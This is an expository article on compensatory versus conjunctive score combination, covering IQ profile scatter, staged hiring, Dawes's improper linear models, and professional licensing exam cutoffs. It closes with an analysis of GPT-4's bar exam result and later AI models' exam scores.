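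James Hale and Catherine Fiorello, who also taught the rule, worked with children who have learning difficulties. Hale, Flanagan and a colleague argued that the point of an assessment is to find out how a child's problem arises and what might help, and that a general score does not show this. Slaughter cites a survey of 1,317 school psychologists in which 62 percent said they follow the rule and do not interpret the full-scale IQ when the indexes differ significantly.

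Instead of the full-scale IQ, some psychologists use the General Ability Index, which leaves out working memory and processing speed. On the WISC-V, the index uses five subtests, so Tom's total would come from scores of 14, 14, 12, 12 and 10, and he would score well above Ida. The adult test, the WAIS-IV, uses ten subtests for its full-scale IQ and six for its General Ability Index, according to *Confirmatory Factor Analysis of WAIS-IV in a Clinical Sample*. The index is still a weighted sum that lets a strong vocabulary make up for weak reasoning, but it gives memory and speed a weight of zero.

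### Does scatter change what the total measures?

The best-known statistical evidence for the rule comes from Fiorello, Hale and colleagues (2002), in *IQ interpretation for children with flat and variable test profiles*. They divided 873 children with full-scale IQs from 80 to 120 into those with at least one statistically significant difference between indexes and those with none. They then calculated how much of the variation in full-scale IQ each index explained alone and how much it explained jointly with other indexes.

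In the 166 children with flat profiles, 89 percent of the variation was shared among indexes and 9 percent was unique to single indexes. In the 707 with variable profiles, the figures were 36 percent and 61 percent. Fiorello and colleagues concluded that the total score may not adequately represent the general ability of about four fifths of ordinary children.

Much of this contrast follows from how they formed the groups. Suppose two normally distributed indexes correlate at 0.5 in the whole population. Among people whose two scores differ by at least 1.5 standard deviations, the correlation is −0.13, and among everyone else it is 0.69. Selecting people whose scores conflict lowers the correlation between those scores within that group, whatever the total score measures.

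Excluding IQs below 80 and above 120 lowers the correlations further, because it removes the children who did well or badly on nearly everything. Jason Dana and Robyn Dawes, the former student of Coombs, criticised a later study by Fiorello's group for the same exclusion.

Slaughter's own data, from 1,211 people who took the WAIS-IV at a university clinic, show the same effect. Most of them had attention or learning disorders. Scores on Vocabulary and on Symbol Search, a test of speed, correlated at 0.50 among the 595 people with flat profiles and at 0.04 among the 616 with gaps of 23 points or more. A general factor accounted for 91 percent of what the subtests had in common in the flat group, but only 47 percent in the scattered group. Slaughter still considers the general score reliable enough to interpret in the scattered group, where its reliability coefficient was 0.70, compared with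 0.91 in the flat group. Slaughter treats 0.50 as the minimum for a useful score but prefers at least 0.75.

A better way to compare the groups is to test for measurement invariance, that is, whether people with the same underlying abilities get the same scores regardless of group. Slaughter reports that Ayoub did this in 2020 with another children's test and found that it measured the same five abilities in a group with scattered scores as in a mixed group. *Construct Validity of IQ in the Presence of Scatter*, published in *Assessment* in April 2026, also takes this approach and describes the rule against using the total as lacking empirical support.

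### Does the total predict less well?

If the total really became meaningless, it should stop predicting how well people do at school. Watkins, Glutting and Lei (2007), in *Validity of the full-scale IQ when there is significant variability*, checked this in three samples of 412, 460 and 136 children, the second of them in special education. Within each sample they matched children with and without significant variability on full-scale IQ, age, gender and ethnicity. Their question can be written as an equation:

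achievement = a + b × IQ + c × V + d × (IQ × V)

Here V is 1 for a child with an uneven profile and 0 for a child with a flat one, and IQ is measured from the sample average. If children with uneven profiles do worse than children with flat ones when both have an average IQ, c is negative. If IQ predicts achievement less strongly for children with uneven profiles, d is negative and flattens the slope. The full-scale IQ predicted reading and mathematics in all three samples, and neither the c term nor the d term added significantly to the prediction.

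The result for c modestly supports letting strengths offset weaknesses when the aim is prediction. A geometric mean, like any average that penalises low scores, puts Tom below Ida. If such an average predicted schoolwork better than the plain sum, children like Tom should do worse at school than children like Ida, but Watkins, Glutting and Lei found no significant sign of this. With a sample of 136, they could easily have missed a small effect, so the result doesn't prove that scatter has none.

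Freberg and colleagues found the same in 2008 for children in special education, using the total to predict achievement about three years later. McGill studied 1,209 children with gaps of at least 23 points on the Kaufman test. He found that the total predicted achievement strongly and the separate factor scores added very little.

Slaughter's results for adults are less one-sided. The table shows how much of the variation in achievement scores the full-scale IQ accounted for alone and together with the four indexes.

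| Achievement | Flat profiles, IQ alone | Flat profiles, IQ and indexes | Scattered profiles, IQ alone | Scattered profiles, IQ and indexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic fluency (timed work) | 45% | 55% | 35% | 58% |
| Basic reading | 32% | 40% | 32% | 46% |
| Basic writing | 26% | 39% | 29% | 49% |
| Mathematical calculation | 47% | 52% | 37% | 53% |

The total is still meaningful for people with scattered profiles. It predicts their reading and writing about as well as it does for people with flat profiles, and their fluency and calculation somewhat less well. But the indexes add more in the scattered group, 14 to 23 percentage points compared with 5 to 13 in the flat group. In a 2013 dissertation on a third test, McGill also found that factor scores added more as scatter increased, especially for reading.

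Slaughter plays down the indexes because no single one added more than 2.4 points. That figure is misleading because it measures what an index adds once the equation contains the total and the other three indexes. Those four scores almost determine the remaining index, since the total comes from the same subtests. Fiorello and colleagues make a related criticism of studies that enter the total first. When Hale and others entered the indexes first, the total added little. The total and the indexes overlap heavily, so which one looks redundant depends largely on which was entered first.

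The equation with the indexes is also a weighted sum, with weights that the analyst fits to the data. Its success is evidence against using the standard weights for people with uneven profiles, but not against adding scores. To support a noncompensatory rule, researchers would have to show that something like the lowest index predicts better than a well-weighted sum.

### How common and how lasting are uneven profiles?

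Large gaps between scores are normal. Slaughter reports that more than half of the people in most tests' norm samples have significant scatter, about the same as the 51 percent at the clinic. A rule that discards the total whenever there is such a gap would discard it for most people. In *Discrepancies in Wechsler Adult Intelligent Scale III profile*, 35 percent of adults with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and 20 percent of typical adults had abnormal scatter, a difference that was not statistically significant.

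Simple probability explains why gaps are so common. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across people, a finding known as the positive manifold, but the correlations are far from perfect. If five normally distributed indexes all correlate with each other at r, the average gap between a person's highest and lowest index is about

15 × 2.33 × √(1 − r)

With r = 0.5 this comes to roughly 25 points, so the average person already exceeds the 23-point threshold. With ten indexes instead of five, the average gap would be about 33 points. A fixed threshold therefore flags more people simply because a test reports more scores. (Whether AI systems' scores hang together as closely as people's is a separate question.)

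Total scores are also much more stable than profiles. Canivez and Watkins (*Long-Term Stability of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children*, 1998) followed 667 students who took the test twice, nearly three years apart on average. The correlation between their two full-scale IQs was 0.91. Borsuk, Watkins and Canivez sorted 585 students into types by the shape of their subtest profiles at two testings three years apart. The agreement between the two sortings was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Watkins and Canivez (*Temporal Stability of WISC–III Subtest Composite*) examined 66 combinations of subtests in 579 students and found six or seven apparent strengths and weaknesses at each of two sittings. Those found at the first sitting recurred at the second only about as often as expected by chance.

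Some of this instability is unavoidable, because subtracting one score from another removes what they share and keeps the errors of both. Suppose two scores have the same spread, each has a reliability of ρ (the share of its variation that isn't measurement error), and they correlate at r. The reliability of their sum is (ρ + r) / (1 + r), and that of their difference is (ρ − r) / (1 − r). If two indexes each have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.5, the reliability is 0.93 for their sum and 0.80 for their difference. For two subtests with the same correlation but a reliability of 0.80 each, the figures are 0.87 and 0.60.

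Even a statistically reliable gap between an index and a child's overall score may not reflect the ability the index is named after. In *The Validity of WISC-V Profiles of Strengths and Weaknesses*, de Jong (2023) simulated a million children from a statistical model of the Dutch WISC-V. When an index differed significantly from the overall score, the underlying ability showed a matching strength or weakness in only 40 to 74 percent of cases. About a fifth to a quarter of the simulated children had a strength that large on any given ability, regardless of their index scores, so a significant gap is fairly weak evidence when the match rate is near 40 percent. Many of the gaps without a match came from skills specific to one subtest. The working memory index, for example, tests memory for both digits and pictures, and a child may be good at only one of them.

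### When one weakness matters more than the total

An IQ of 100 is still a poor description of Tom. If his low scores hold up on a second test, a teacher who expects average performance will underestimate him in discussion and overestimate how quickly he can copy from the board. Slaughter's scattered group showed a milder version of this pattern, averaging 112 for verbal comprehension, 91 for processing speed and 101 for full-scale IQ.

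This matters most when an institution sets a cutoff for the total score. Gifted children tend to do better on verbal, reasoning and spatial tests than on memory and speed, so a programme that selects by full-scale IQ can turn away a child with outstanding reasoning. Romano (2024), in *Giftedness and Twice Exceptionality in Children Suspected of ADHD*, used the General Ability Index because gifted children with a learning disorder can miss out on such programmes when nobody recognises that they are gifted. But the General Ability Index would be the wrong score for deciding whether Tom needs extra time in exams, because it leaves out processing speed, and a strong vocabulary can't make up for slow writing if the exam ends before he has finished.

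Psychologists who favour profiles sometimes also use them to choose teaching methods, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Slaughter cites a 2016 meta-analysis by Burns and colleagues, who found mostly small effects when reading and mathematics teaching was based on cognitive scores. A low index is a good reason to test the skill directly, for instance by comparing Tom's ordinary written work with and without extra time.

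A full-scale IQ score can predict well on average and still describe an individual badly. In Slaughter's data, predictions of academic fluency from the full-scale IQ had a typical error of about 9.7 points for people with flat profiles and 11.2 for people with scattered ones, on a scale with a standard deviation of 15. A college forecasting results for a whole intake loses little accuracy by using the full-scale score for everyone. Using the index scores as well would cut the error for the scattered group to about 9.1 points, which is worthwhile when the decision concerns one student and the scores are already on file.

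## Should employers add up applicants' scores or screen in stages?

An employer that uses several tests can add up each applicant's scores or eliminate applicants in stages. Under compensatory selection, every applicant takes every test, and the employer ranks them by a weighted sum of their scores. Ideally, the weights come from a regression of past employees' job performance on their test scores. Under multiple-hurdle selection, everyone takes the first test, only those who do well enough take the next one, and so on. This is a conjunctive rule applied one stage at a time, so applicants who fail an early test can't make up for it with a high score on a later one.

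### One pool of applicants, two designs

Suppose eight people apply for two jobs. A written test costs $35 per person and an interview costs $100. In past records, the test and the interview predict performance equally well and their scores have the same spread, so regression gives them equal weights.

| Applicant | Written test | Interview | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 82 | 60 | 71 |
| Ben | 78 | 58 | 68 |
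| Carla | 74 | 80 | 77 |
| Dev | 70 | 66 | 68 |
| Ewa | 66 | 95 | 80.5 |
| Finn | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Grace | 52 | 72 | 62 |
| Hugo | 45 | 55 | 50 |

An employer who tests and interviews everyone spends $1,080 and hires Ewa and Carla. An employer who interviews only the four applicants with the best written test scores spends $680. If that employer then chooses on the interview alone, Carla and Dev get the jobs. This saves $400 but eliminates Ewa, the strongest applicant, after the written test. Because nobody interviewed her, the company will never be able to see the mistake in its records.

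The employer can recover part of the loss at no cost by using the written test scores again in the final choice. Among the four finalists, Carla and Asha have the highest averages, so Asha replaces Dev.

### What the savings cost

In *The Utility of Personnel Selection Decisions*, Ock and Oswald (2018) simulated both adding up applicants' scores (compensatory selection) and screening in stages. Compensatory selection led to higher expected job performance, and in most conditions it was also the better value after accounting for testing costs.

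De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2006), in *Predicting adverse impact and mean criterion performance in multistage selection*, calculated what happens when an employer hires 200 people from 1,000 applicants, of whom 80 percent are White and 20 percent Black. They took their inputs from earlier reviews of hiring research. A cognitive ability test and a structured interview each correlate at 0.30 with job performance, and they correlate at 0.24 with each other. Black applicants average 1.00 standard deviation lower than White applicants on the test, 0.23 lower in the interview and 0.45 lower in job performance. The test costs $35 and the interview $100.

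The table shows five of their 22 designs and adds a first row derived from the same assumptions. Performance is in standard deviations above the average applicant, and the hiring ratio is the share of Black applicants hired divided by the share of White applicants hired.

| Design (share passing each stage) | Performance of those hired | Hiring ratio | Testing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and interview for everyone, added | 0.57 | 0.28 | $135,000 |
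| Test (50%), then interview (40%) | 0.52 | 0.34 | $85,000 |
| Interview (50%), then test (40%) | 0.53 | 0.25 | $117,500 |
| Test (33%), then interview (67%) | 0.53 | 0.25 | $68,333 |
| Interview (33%), then test (67%) | 0.52 | 0.33 | $111,667 |
| Test (70%), conscientiousness questionnaire (41%), interview (70%) | 0.47 | 0.46 | $88,071 |

The first staged design saves $250 per hire compared with adding the scores, but it lowers the average performance of the people hired by about 0.05 standard deviations. It is therefore worthwhile only if one standard deviation of performance is worth less than about $5,000 to the employer over the time a person stays. That seems far too low for most skilled jobs. If a standard deviation were worth $20,000, interviewing only half the applicants would save $250 per hire but lose about $1,000 in performance.

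Hurdles look better when the later stages are expensive. *Compensatory vs multiple hurdle simulation*, a software example based on Ock and Oswald's study, has 500 applicants, a first stage that costs $100 per applicant and passes a quarter of them, and a second stage that costs $900 per applicant and passes 80 percent of those who remain. The staged design costs $162,500, while giving everyone both stages costs $500,000, a difference of $3,375 for each of the 100 people hired. To justify the extra cost, testing everyone has to improve the average hire by about 0.06 standard deviations of performance if a standard deviation is worth $60,000, or 0.17 if it is worth $20,000.

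The other good reason for a hurdle is a true minimum, below which a person can't do the work. De Corte and colleagues give the example of a job that requires lifting 35 pounds. Rejecting someone who can't lift that much loses nothing, however well they interview. But they point out that performance often rises steadily with test scores, with no score marking a natural minimum. The cutoff then mostly reflects how many people the employer can see at the next stage.

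A hurdle can also give a weak test too much influence. The conscientiousness questionnaire in the last row correlates at only 0.18 with performance, yet it eliminates 59 percent of the people who reach it. Regression would give it a small weight, but as a hurdle its influence depends on how many people it removes. The design in that row produces the weakest hires in the table.

### The order of the stages

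De Corte and colleagues found that if the stages are equally strict, an employer worried about the gap between groups on the cognitive test usually makes hiring more unequal by saving the test for the end, even though fewer people then have to take it. When each stage passes about 45 percent, the hiring ratio is 0.31 with the test first and 0.27 with the interview first.

This happens because the two scores are correlated. Black applicants who pass the cognitive test also tend to interview well, so the gap in interview scores shrinks from 0.23 to 0.06 among those who pass. Starting with the interview only narrows the gap in test scores from 1.00 to 0.96. The advantage of putting the test first disappears if the scores are uncorrelated. It reverses when the test is the stricter stage, as the fourth and fifth rows of the table show.

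Sackett and Roth (1996), in *Multi-stage selection strategies*, had already warned against general advice. They simulated 14 ways of using two predictors and found that the results depended on how strict each stage was. The best choice also depended on how much the firm valued performance relative to minority representation. De Corte and colleagues looked for more general rules and reached the same conclusion.

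They suggest that employers instead calculate the results of many designs and discard any that another design beats on quality, diversity and cost. For example, interviewing first and passing 50 percent gives almost the same performance and hiring ratio as testing first and passing 33 percent, but costs about $49,000 more. The remaining designs are called Pareto optimal. An employer who prefers the last design in the table to the second accepts a drop of 0.05 in performance and a slightly higher cost in exchange for a hiring ratio of 0.46 instead of 0.34. So even an employer who screens in stages has to make a compensatory judgment about which stages to use.

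The exact figures are uncertain. De Corte and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times for eight designs, varying the correlations and the gaps between groups. In 90 percent of the runs, the hiring ratio for the last design was between 0.31 and 0.62. The ranking of the designs was more stable, because changes in the inputs tended to move all the ratios in the same direction.

### Can a fair total excuse an unfair hurdle?

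In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether an employer could defend one stage of a selection process by pointing to the final result. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a Connecticut welfare agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep those jobs, they first had to pass a written exam. They failed it, and their experience as supervisors couldn't make up for the score.

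| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54.17%) | 206 (79.54%) |
| Promoted | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) |

Black candidates passed at about 68 percent of the rate of White candidates. Federal guidelines generally treat anything below 80 percent as evidence of adverse impact, where a procedure disproportionately excludes a group. (All 22 of De Corte and colleagues' designs also fall below 80 percent.) But about a month before the trial, the state promoted 42 percent of the Black candidates who had passed and 17 percent of the White ones. This gave Black candidates the higher promotion rate overall, and the state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

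The Court rejected the argument by five votes to four, in effect refusing to let a later stage compensate for an earlier one. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects each employee's opportunity to compete, so promoting other Black candidates did nothing for those the exam had excluded. The state could still defend the exam by showing that it measured skills a supervisor needs.

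Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters, replied that the employees had relied on group statistics to prove their case, so the state should be able to answer with group statistics for the whole process. He feared that employers would give up tests, pay for expensive validation studies or hire by quota.

Powell also noticed that the ruling applied to screening in stages but not to adding up scores. If an employer combines the exam score with everything else in a single decision, there is no separate barrier to challenge, and only the final hiring rates matter. Connecticut could then have legally promoted about seven Black candidates instead of 11, because that would have made the promotion rates equal. The choice between adding and screening can therefore change what an employer is legally liable for without making the outcome fairer.

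### How precise do the weights have to be?

Few employers have enough records to estimate regression weights well. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that this matters surprisingly little. In 1974, he and his colleague Corrigan had compared predictions that expert judges or students made from a set of scores with weighted sums of the same scores, standardised to have the same spread. The weights were equal, random apart from having the right sign, or estimated by regression. The table shows how closely each kind of prediction correlated with the actual outcomes.

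| What they predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

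Equal weights beat the average judge every time, and they beat regression except for the psychiatric patients. That exception fits Dawes's rule of thumb that regression needs at least 15 to 20 cases per predictor to beat equal weights. There were 78 patients per score (861 patients and 11 scores), but only 9 Illinois students per score (90 students and 10 scores).

Moderate errors in the weights do little harm because sums with different weights still rank people similarly. If two scores X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, even though each sum doubles a different score. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, as related abilities often do, the two sums correlate at 0.93. If X and Y correlate at −0.5, the sums correlate at only 0.50, so the choice of weights matters a great deal.

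Equal weights also require that a higher score on each predictor always predicts better performance, whatever the other scores are. Dawes thought people are good at choosing such predictors but bad at combining them. Equal weights can work well even when the relationship isn't a straight line. In one laboratory task, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness. The true value was calculated by multiplying these in pairs and adding the products, yet an equally weighted sum correlated with it at 0.97.

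This is good evidence for adding scores instead of combining them by intuition, but the judges saw only the scores that went into the formula, and a real interviewer may learn something that isn't in any score. Also, the figure of 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee is based on only 23 students, all of whom the committee had already admitted.

The evidence doesn't directly compare adding up scores with screening in stages either, but it does count against the common design of screening applicants with a formula and leaving the final choice to human judgment. Dawes knew of four universities that used a formula to select graduate students, and all four used it this way. This design drops the formula, which is the better method, when the remaining applicants are hardest to tell apart.

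### Do people who say they use cutoffs really use them?

Researchers can also fit a weighted sum to a judge's own decisions. Such models often predict outcomes better than the judge does. Dawes reports that this was true for 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists Goldberg studied in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Dawes first thought that the models captured the judges' expertise and removed their inconsistency, but he changed his mind when random weights did about as well as the fitted ones.

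*Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) explains why adding up scores can work even when a job has strict cutoffs. Suppose a job requires a true skill level of at least 60 on each of two tests, but each measured score is typically off by 10 points. If the errors are independent and the employer knows nothing else, an applicant who scores 65.5 on both tests has about an even chance of meeting both requirements. So does one who scores 61 and 74.5. An employer who wants the people most likely to qualify should therefore let a high score on one test partly make up for a marginal score on the other, even though the skills themselves can't substitute for each other. As the errors grow, the best dividing line between accepting and rejecting gets closer to the straight line of a weighted sum.

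A linear model's good fit is therefore weak evidence that a judge adds scores. Dawes called linear models "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit too easily. *Probabilistic subset conjunction* gives a similar warning about regressions fitted to noisy yes-or-no decisions.

Some studies have found signs of other rules. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalysed clinicians' diagnoses from personality profiles and found that models including the scatter within each profile fitted better than a weighted sum. In Ogilvie's experiments, the conjunctive model described people's judgments more accurately under some conditions, but not in general. To find out whether a manager has a cutoff, a researcher would have to show them applicants like Uneven, who are excellent at everything except one thing.

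## How do licensing exams combine their parts, and what did it mean that an AI passed one?

A licensing board can license everyone who is good enough, unlike an employer picking the best applicants for a fixed number of jobs, so it needs a cutoff. It has to decide whether to apply that cutoff to the total score or to every part. American exams for lawyers, accountants and doctors differ on this.

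### Where the exams put their cutoffs

Most US states test would-be lawyers with the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE). The older version, which most of them are replacing between July 2026 and July 2028, has multiple-choice questions, essays, and a performance test in which candidates do a typical legal task, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents. The multiple-choice questions count for 50 percent of the total, the essays for 30 and the performance test for 20, according to *Legacy UBE Scores*, a page from the National Conference of Bar Examiners. The multiple-choice half and the written half, made up of the essays and performance test, are each worth up to 200 of the 400 points, and a candidate can make up for a point lost on one half with a point gained on the other.

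Only the total score has a cutoff, which each state sets. The minimums NCBE lists range from 260 in states such as Missouri to 270 in states such as Texas. A candidate with 265 passes in Missouri but fails in New York, where the minimum is 266.

A few places also set minimums on parts of their bar exams, according to NCBE's summary of local rules. South Dakota requires at least 133 on the multiple-choice part and an average of 75 percent on the written part. Palau has required 120 on the multiple-choice part and 65 on each individual component. Nevada requires a scaled score of 75 or higher on at least three essays, so a candidate can still pass with one or two bad essays.

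Candidates first took the new version, the NextGen UBE, in July 2026. It is still compensatory. Standalone multiple-choice questions count for 49 percent of the score, sets that mix question types for 21 percent, and longer performance tasks for 30 percent, according to *The NextGen Bar Exam Is Here*, a guide from Themis Bar Review, which sells preparation courses. The main change to the scoring is that candidates get one score from 500 to 750, with no separate multiple-choice and written scores (NCBE, *NextGen UBE Scores & Score Portability*). Most states that have chosen a cutoff have put it between 610 and 620.

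To become a Certified Public Accountant (CPA), a candidate must pass three core sections, on auditing, financial accounting, and tax and regulation, plus one specialised section of their choice. Each requires at least 75 on a scale from 0 to 99, according to *Learn more about CPA Exam scoring and pass rates* (2025) from AICPA, the professional body that maintains the exam. Within a section, scores compensate for each other. Multiple-choice questions and case-study tasks count for half each, except in the section on information systems, where the split is 60 to 40. Good multiple-choice answers on auditing can therefore make up for poor case studies in that section, but not for a low score in the tax section.

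In 2024 the pass rates for the CPA exam's three core sections were 46, 40 and 63 percent. If the results were unrelated, only about 11 percent of candidates would pass all three with one attempt at each. Real candidates should do better, because someone strong in one section is probably strong in the others. They can also retake sections they fail, and after passing one section they have at least 30 months to pass the rest, according to AICPA's *What to expect from the CPA Exam*.

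The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) consists of three exams, called Steps. Students at US medical schools typically take the first in their second year, the second in their fourth year and the third during the first year of residency, the supervised training that follows medical school (USMLE's *The Path to Licensure*). They have to pass all three. USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring* lists minimum scores of 218 for Step 2 and 200 for Step 3, while Step 1 results have been only pass or fail since 2022. Adding the scores would make little sense, because a 220 on Step 2 doesn't represent the same level as a 220 on Step 3 (USMLE, 2024). Within each Step, scoring is compensatory. In Step 3, for example, results on simulated cases count toward the same score as the multiple-choice answers.

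### How often do separate cutoffs fail the wrong people?

Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, describe a student who scores 20 in geometry, where the cutoff is 26, and 36 in algebra, where it is 30. The student fails if both cutoffs must be met but passes if only the total counts, because the scores and the cutoffs both add up to 56. Zieky and Perie favour totals for many school subjects, partly because a longer set of questions gives a more reliable score. They make an exception for tests of English as a foreign language, because reading English well doesn't make up for being unable to speak it.

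The bar examiners rely on the same argument about reliability. Schwartz (2026), who directs NCBE's work on test measurement, writes that a licensing decision should use the most reliable score available, which is almost always the overall one. This is a good reason to distrust a small difference between two part scores, but it doesn't settle whether knowing contract law should make up for not knowing criminal law.

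An exam with a separate cutoff for each part can fail many competent candidates. Suppose it has five parts, and a competent candidate has a 0.9 chance of passing each. If the measurement errors on the five parts are independent, the candidate's chance of passing all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, even if the abilities being tested are related. About four in ten competent candidates would therefore fail.

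The table compares three ways to reduce these false failures, assuming that each part score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points and that candidates learn nothing between attempts. With an error of that size, the competent candidate's true level is about 13 points above each cutoff. Two other candidates are just as good on four parts, but on the fifth, one's true level is 5 points below the cutoff and the other's is 30 points below.

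| Rule | Competent on all five parts | 5 points short on one | 30 points short on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cutoffs, one attempt | 59% pass | 20% pass | 0.1% pass |
| Five cutoffs, one resit per part | 95% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Five cutoffs, two resits per part | 99.5% | 67% | 0.4% |
| One cutoff, for the average | 99.8% | 98% | 83% |

Resits and averaging both let nearly all competent candidates pass. Resits also help weaker candidates who are just below a cutoff and need only a little luck. Averaging also passes most candidates with a serious gap, because scoring 13 points above the cutoff on each of four parts outweighs falling 30 points short on the fifth. A board that worries about serious gaps should therefore prefer separate cutoffs with resits, while one that worries mainly about the cost and delay of failing good candidates may prefer averaging.

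*The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) estimated these errors for a real set of exams. Medical students at Heidelberg had to pass two written exams and a practical one, and could retake each twice. Of the 147 students who took all three, seven failed at least one. The paper used a statistical model to estimate how many students truly met the standard in every subject. The table scales the results to 10,000 students.

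| | Below the standard and failed | Below the standard but passed | Met the standard but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each exam | 192 | 40 | 340 |
| Up to three attempts at each | 108 | 124 | 22 |

With one attempt, nearly two thirds of the students who fail should have passed. With three attempts, hardly anyone fails unfairly, but more than half of the students below the standard pass. That last figure is pessimistic because it assumes that students who fail don't study before trying again. All three exams had respectable reliabilities, above 0.75. The errors arise because so few students were below the standard, and most of those were only slightly below it, where a small error changes the result.

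Möltner and colleagues' results also qualify Zieky and Perie's claim that the least reliable part controls the result when candidates must pass every part. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, the combined decision was about as accurate as the best of the three single decisions.

Other researchers have compared the rules more generally. Haladyna and Hess (1999), in *An Evaluation of Conjunctive and Compensatory Standard-Setting Strategies for Test Decisions*, warned that separate cutoffs depend on part scores, which are less reliable than the total. Douglas (2007), in *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions*, ran simulations that varied the number of tests, their correlations and the number of chances to pass. Adding up the scores worked well in almost all conditions, while extra chances to pass had mixed effects. Yocarini, Bouwmeester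 and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Comparison of Decision Accuracy of Complex Compensatory Decision Rules*, found that which rule is more accurate depends on how reliable the tests are, how strongly they correlate and how many resits candidates get.

In this kind of research, a pass-fail decision is usually considered accurate if the candidate would get the same result on tests with no error. A rule based on the total score can therefore be very accurate and still pass someone who knows no criminal law, because that person would also pass with error-free scores. A board can use these studies to learn how reliably it applies its standard, but whether the standard should allow such a gap in knowledge depends on how the gap would affect clients or patients.

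### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. OpenAI's technical report gave the score as 298 out of 400. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, around the bottom 10 percent.

In *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and colleagues reported that GPT-4 got about 76 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, which they converted to 157 points out of 200. Its written answers averaged 4.2 out of 6, which they converted to 140 out of 200. The total of 297 is 27 points above 270, the highest cutoff now in use for this version of the exam.

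GPT-4 would probably still have passed if each half of the exam had had its own minimum. If a state with a cutoff of 270 had required 135 on each half, GPT-4 would have passed the written half by only five points. If its written answers had averaged 4.0 instead of 4.2, the same conversion would have given it 133 on that half, and it would have failed despite a total of 290. Under the actual rule, it could have scored as low as 113 on the written half and still passed. Its total was therefore strong evidence that it could answer multiple-choice questions about law, but much weaker evidence that it could write like a competent lawyer.

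South Dakota's rule would have been harder for GPT-4 to satisfy. Its multiple-choice score of 157 is far above the state's minimum of 133, but its written score of 4.2 out of 6 is 70 percent, and the state requires 75 percent. This last comparison is rough because the two marking scales may not match.

The written score is also less certain than the multiple-choice score. Katz and colleagues' 140 is 70 percent of 200. In a real exam, state graders mark the written answers and NCBE scales the marks to the multiple-choice scores, so the scaled score for an average of 4.2 depends on how the other candidates did. Eric Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024) but questioned how the researchers had graded the essays.

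Martínez mainly challenged the claim about the top 10 percent. He took the reported scores as given and compared them with those of several groups of people.

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | GPT-4's percentile, written parts |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | |
| July candidates in Illinois | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | about 62nd | about 42nd |
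| Candidates who passed (estimate) | about 48th | about 15th |

Many people who take the February exam failed in July, and they tend to score lower, so the same total ranks higher in February. NCBE warns candidates about this. Schwartz notes that someone with similar scores in both months may beat a very different percentage of candidates each time, and advises against comparing these percentages between sittings.

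None of these groups is right for every purpose. People who passed are the best comparison for a claim about lawyers, and compared with them, GPT-4 was about average overall and near the bottom in writing. First-time candidates might be a better comparison for deciding whether a law student should worry about competition. Definitions of AGI that mention a percentile require the same choice. But whether GPT-4 passed doesn't depend on the comparison group, because the cutoff is a fixed score. Martínez's percentiles therefore weaken the claim that GPT-4 outperformed most lawyers, but they don't refute the claim that its total was high enough to pass.

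The imbalance between the two halves was visible only because the older exam scores them separately. A candidate with the same imbalance on the NextGen exam would get a single score, along with the percentage of people they outscored on each type of question and in each area of law. Schwartz cautions against using those percentages to split the exam into independent parts. This is sensible for human candidates, whose part scores often differ by chance, but evaluators who suspect an AI system performs unevenly should give it enough questions of each type to measure the parts separately.

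### Later models and higher scores

Newer models have done so well on some professional exams that the choice of rule makes little difference. Jaisal Patel and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025), gave several models 980 questions from mock exams for the three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification for investment professionals. Human candidates have to pass the levels in order, and most of the models passed all three. Gemini 3.0 Pro got 97.6 percent on the first level, and GPT-5 got 94.3 percent on the second. On the third level, the best scores were 86.4 percent on multiple-choice questions and 92.0 percent on written answers, so the written part was no longer an obvious weakness.

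In medicine, the company OpenEvidence reported in August 2025 that its system had scored 100 percent on the USMLE. Human candidates typically need to answer about 60 percent of the questions correctly to pass, according to USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts*. A system that gets every question right passes under any rule for combining the parts.

High scores on every part of an exam remove one reason to doubt a pass, because no strong score made up for a weak one. The test-taker may still be weak in abilities that the exam doesn't test.

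### What a pass assumes about the candidate

A licensing exam doesn't have to test everything the job requires, because a licence also has other conditions. The AICPA lists education, experience and ethics requirements alongside the CPA exam. Doctors need a medical degree and supervised clinical training, and each state's medical board sets further rules. Bar authorities typically require a law degree and investigate an applicant's character. A high exam score can't make up for failing one of these conditions, so the licensing system is conjunctive even when the exam is not.

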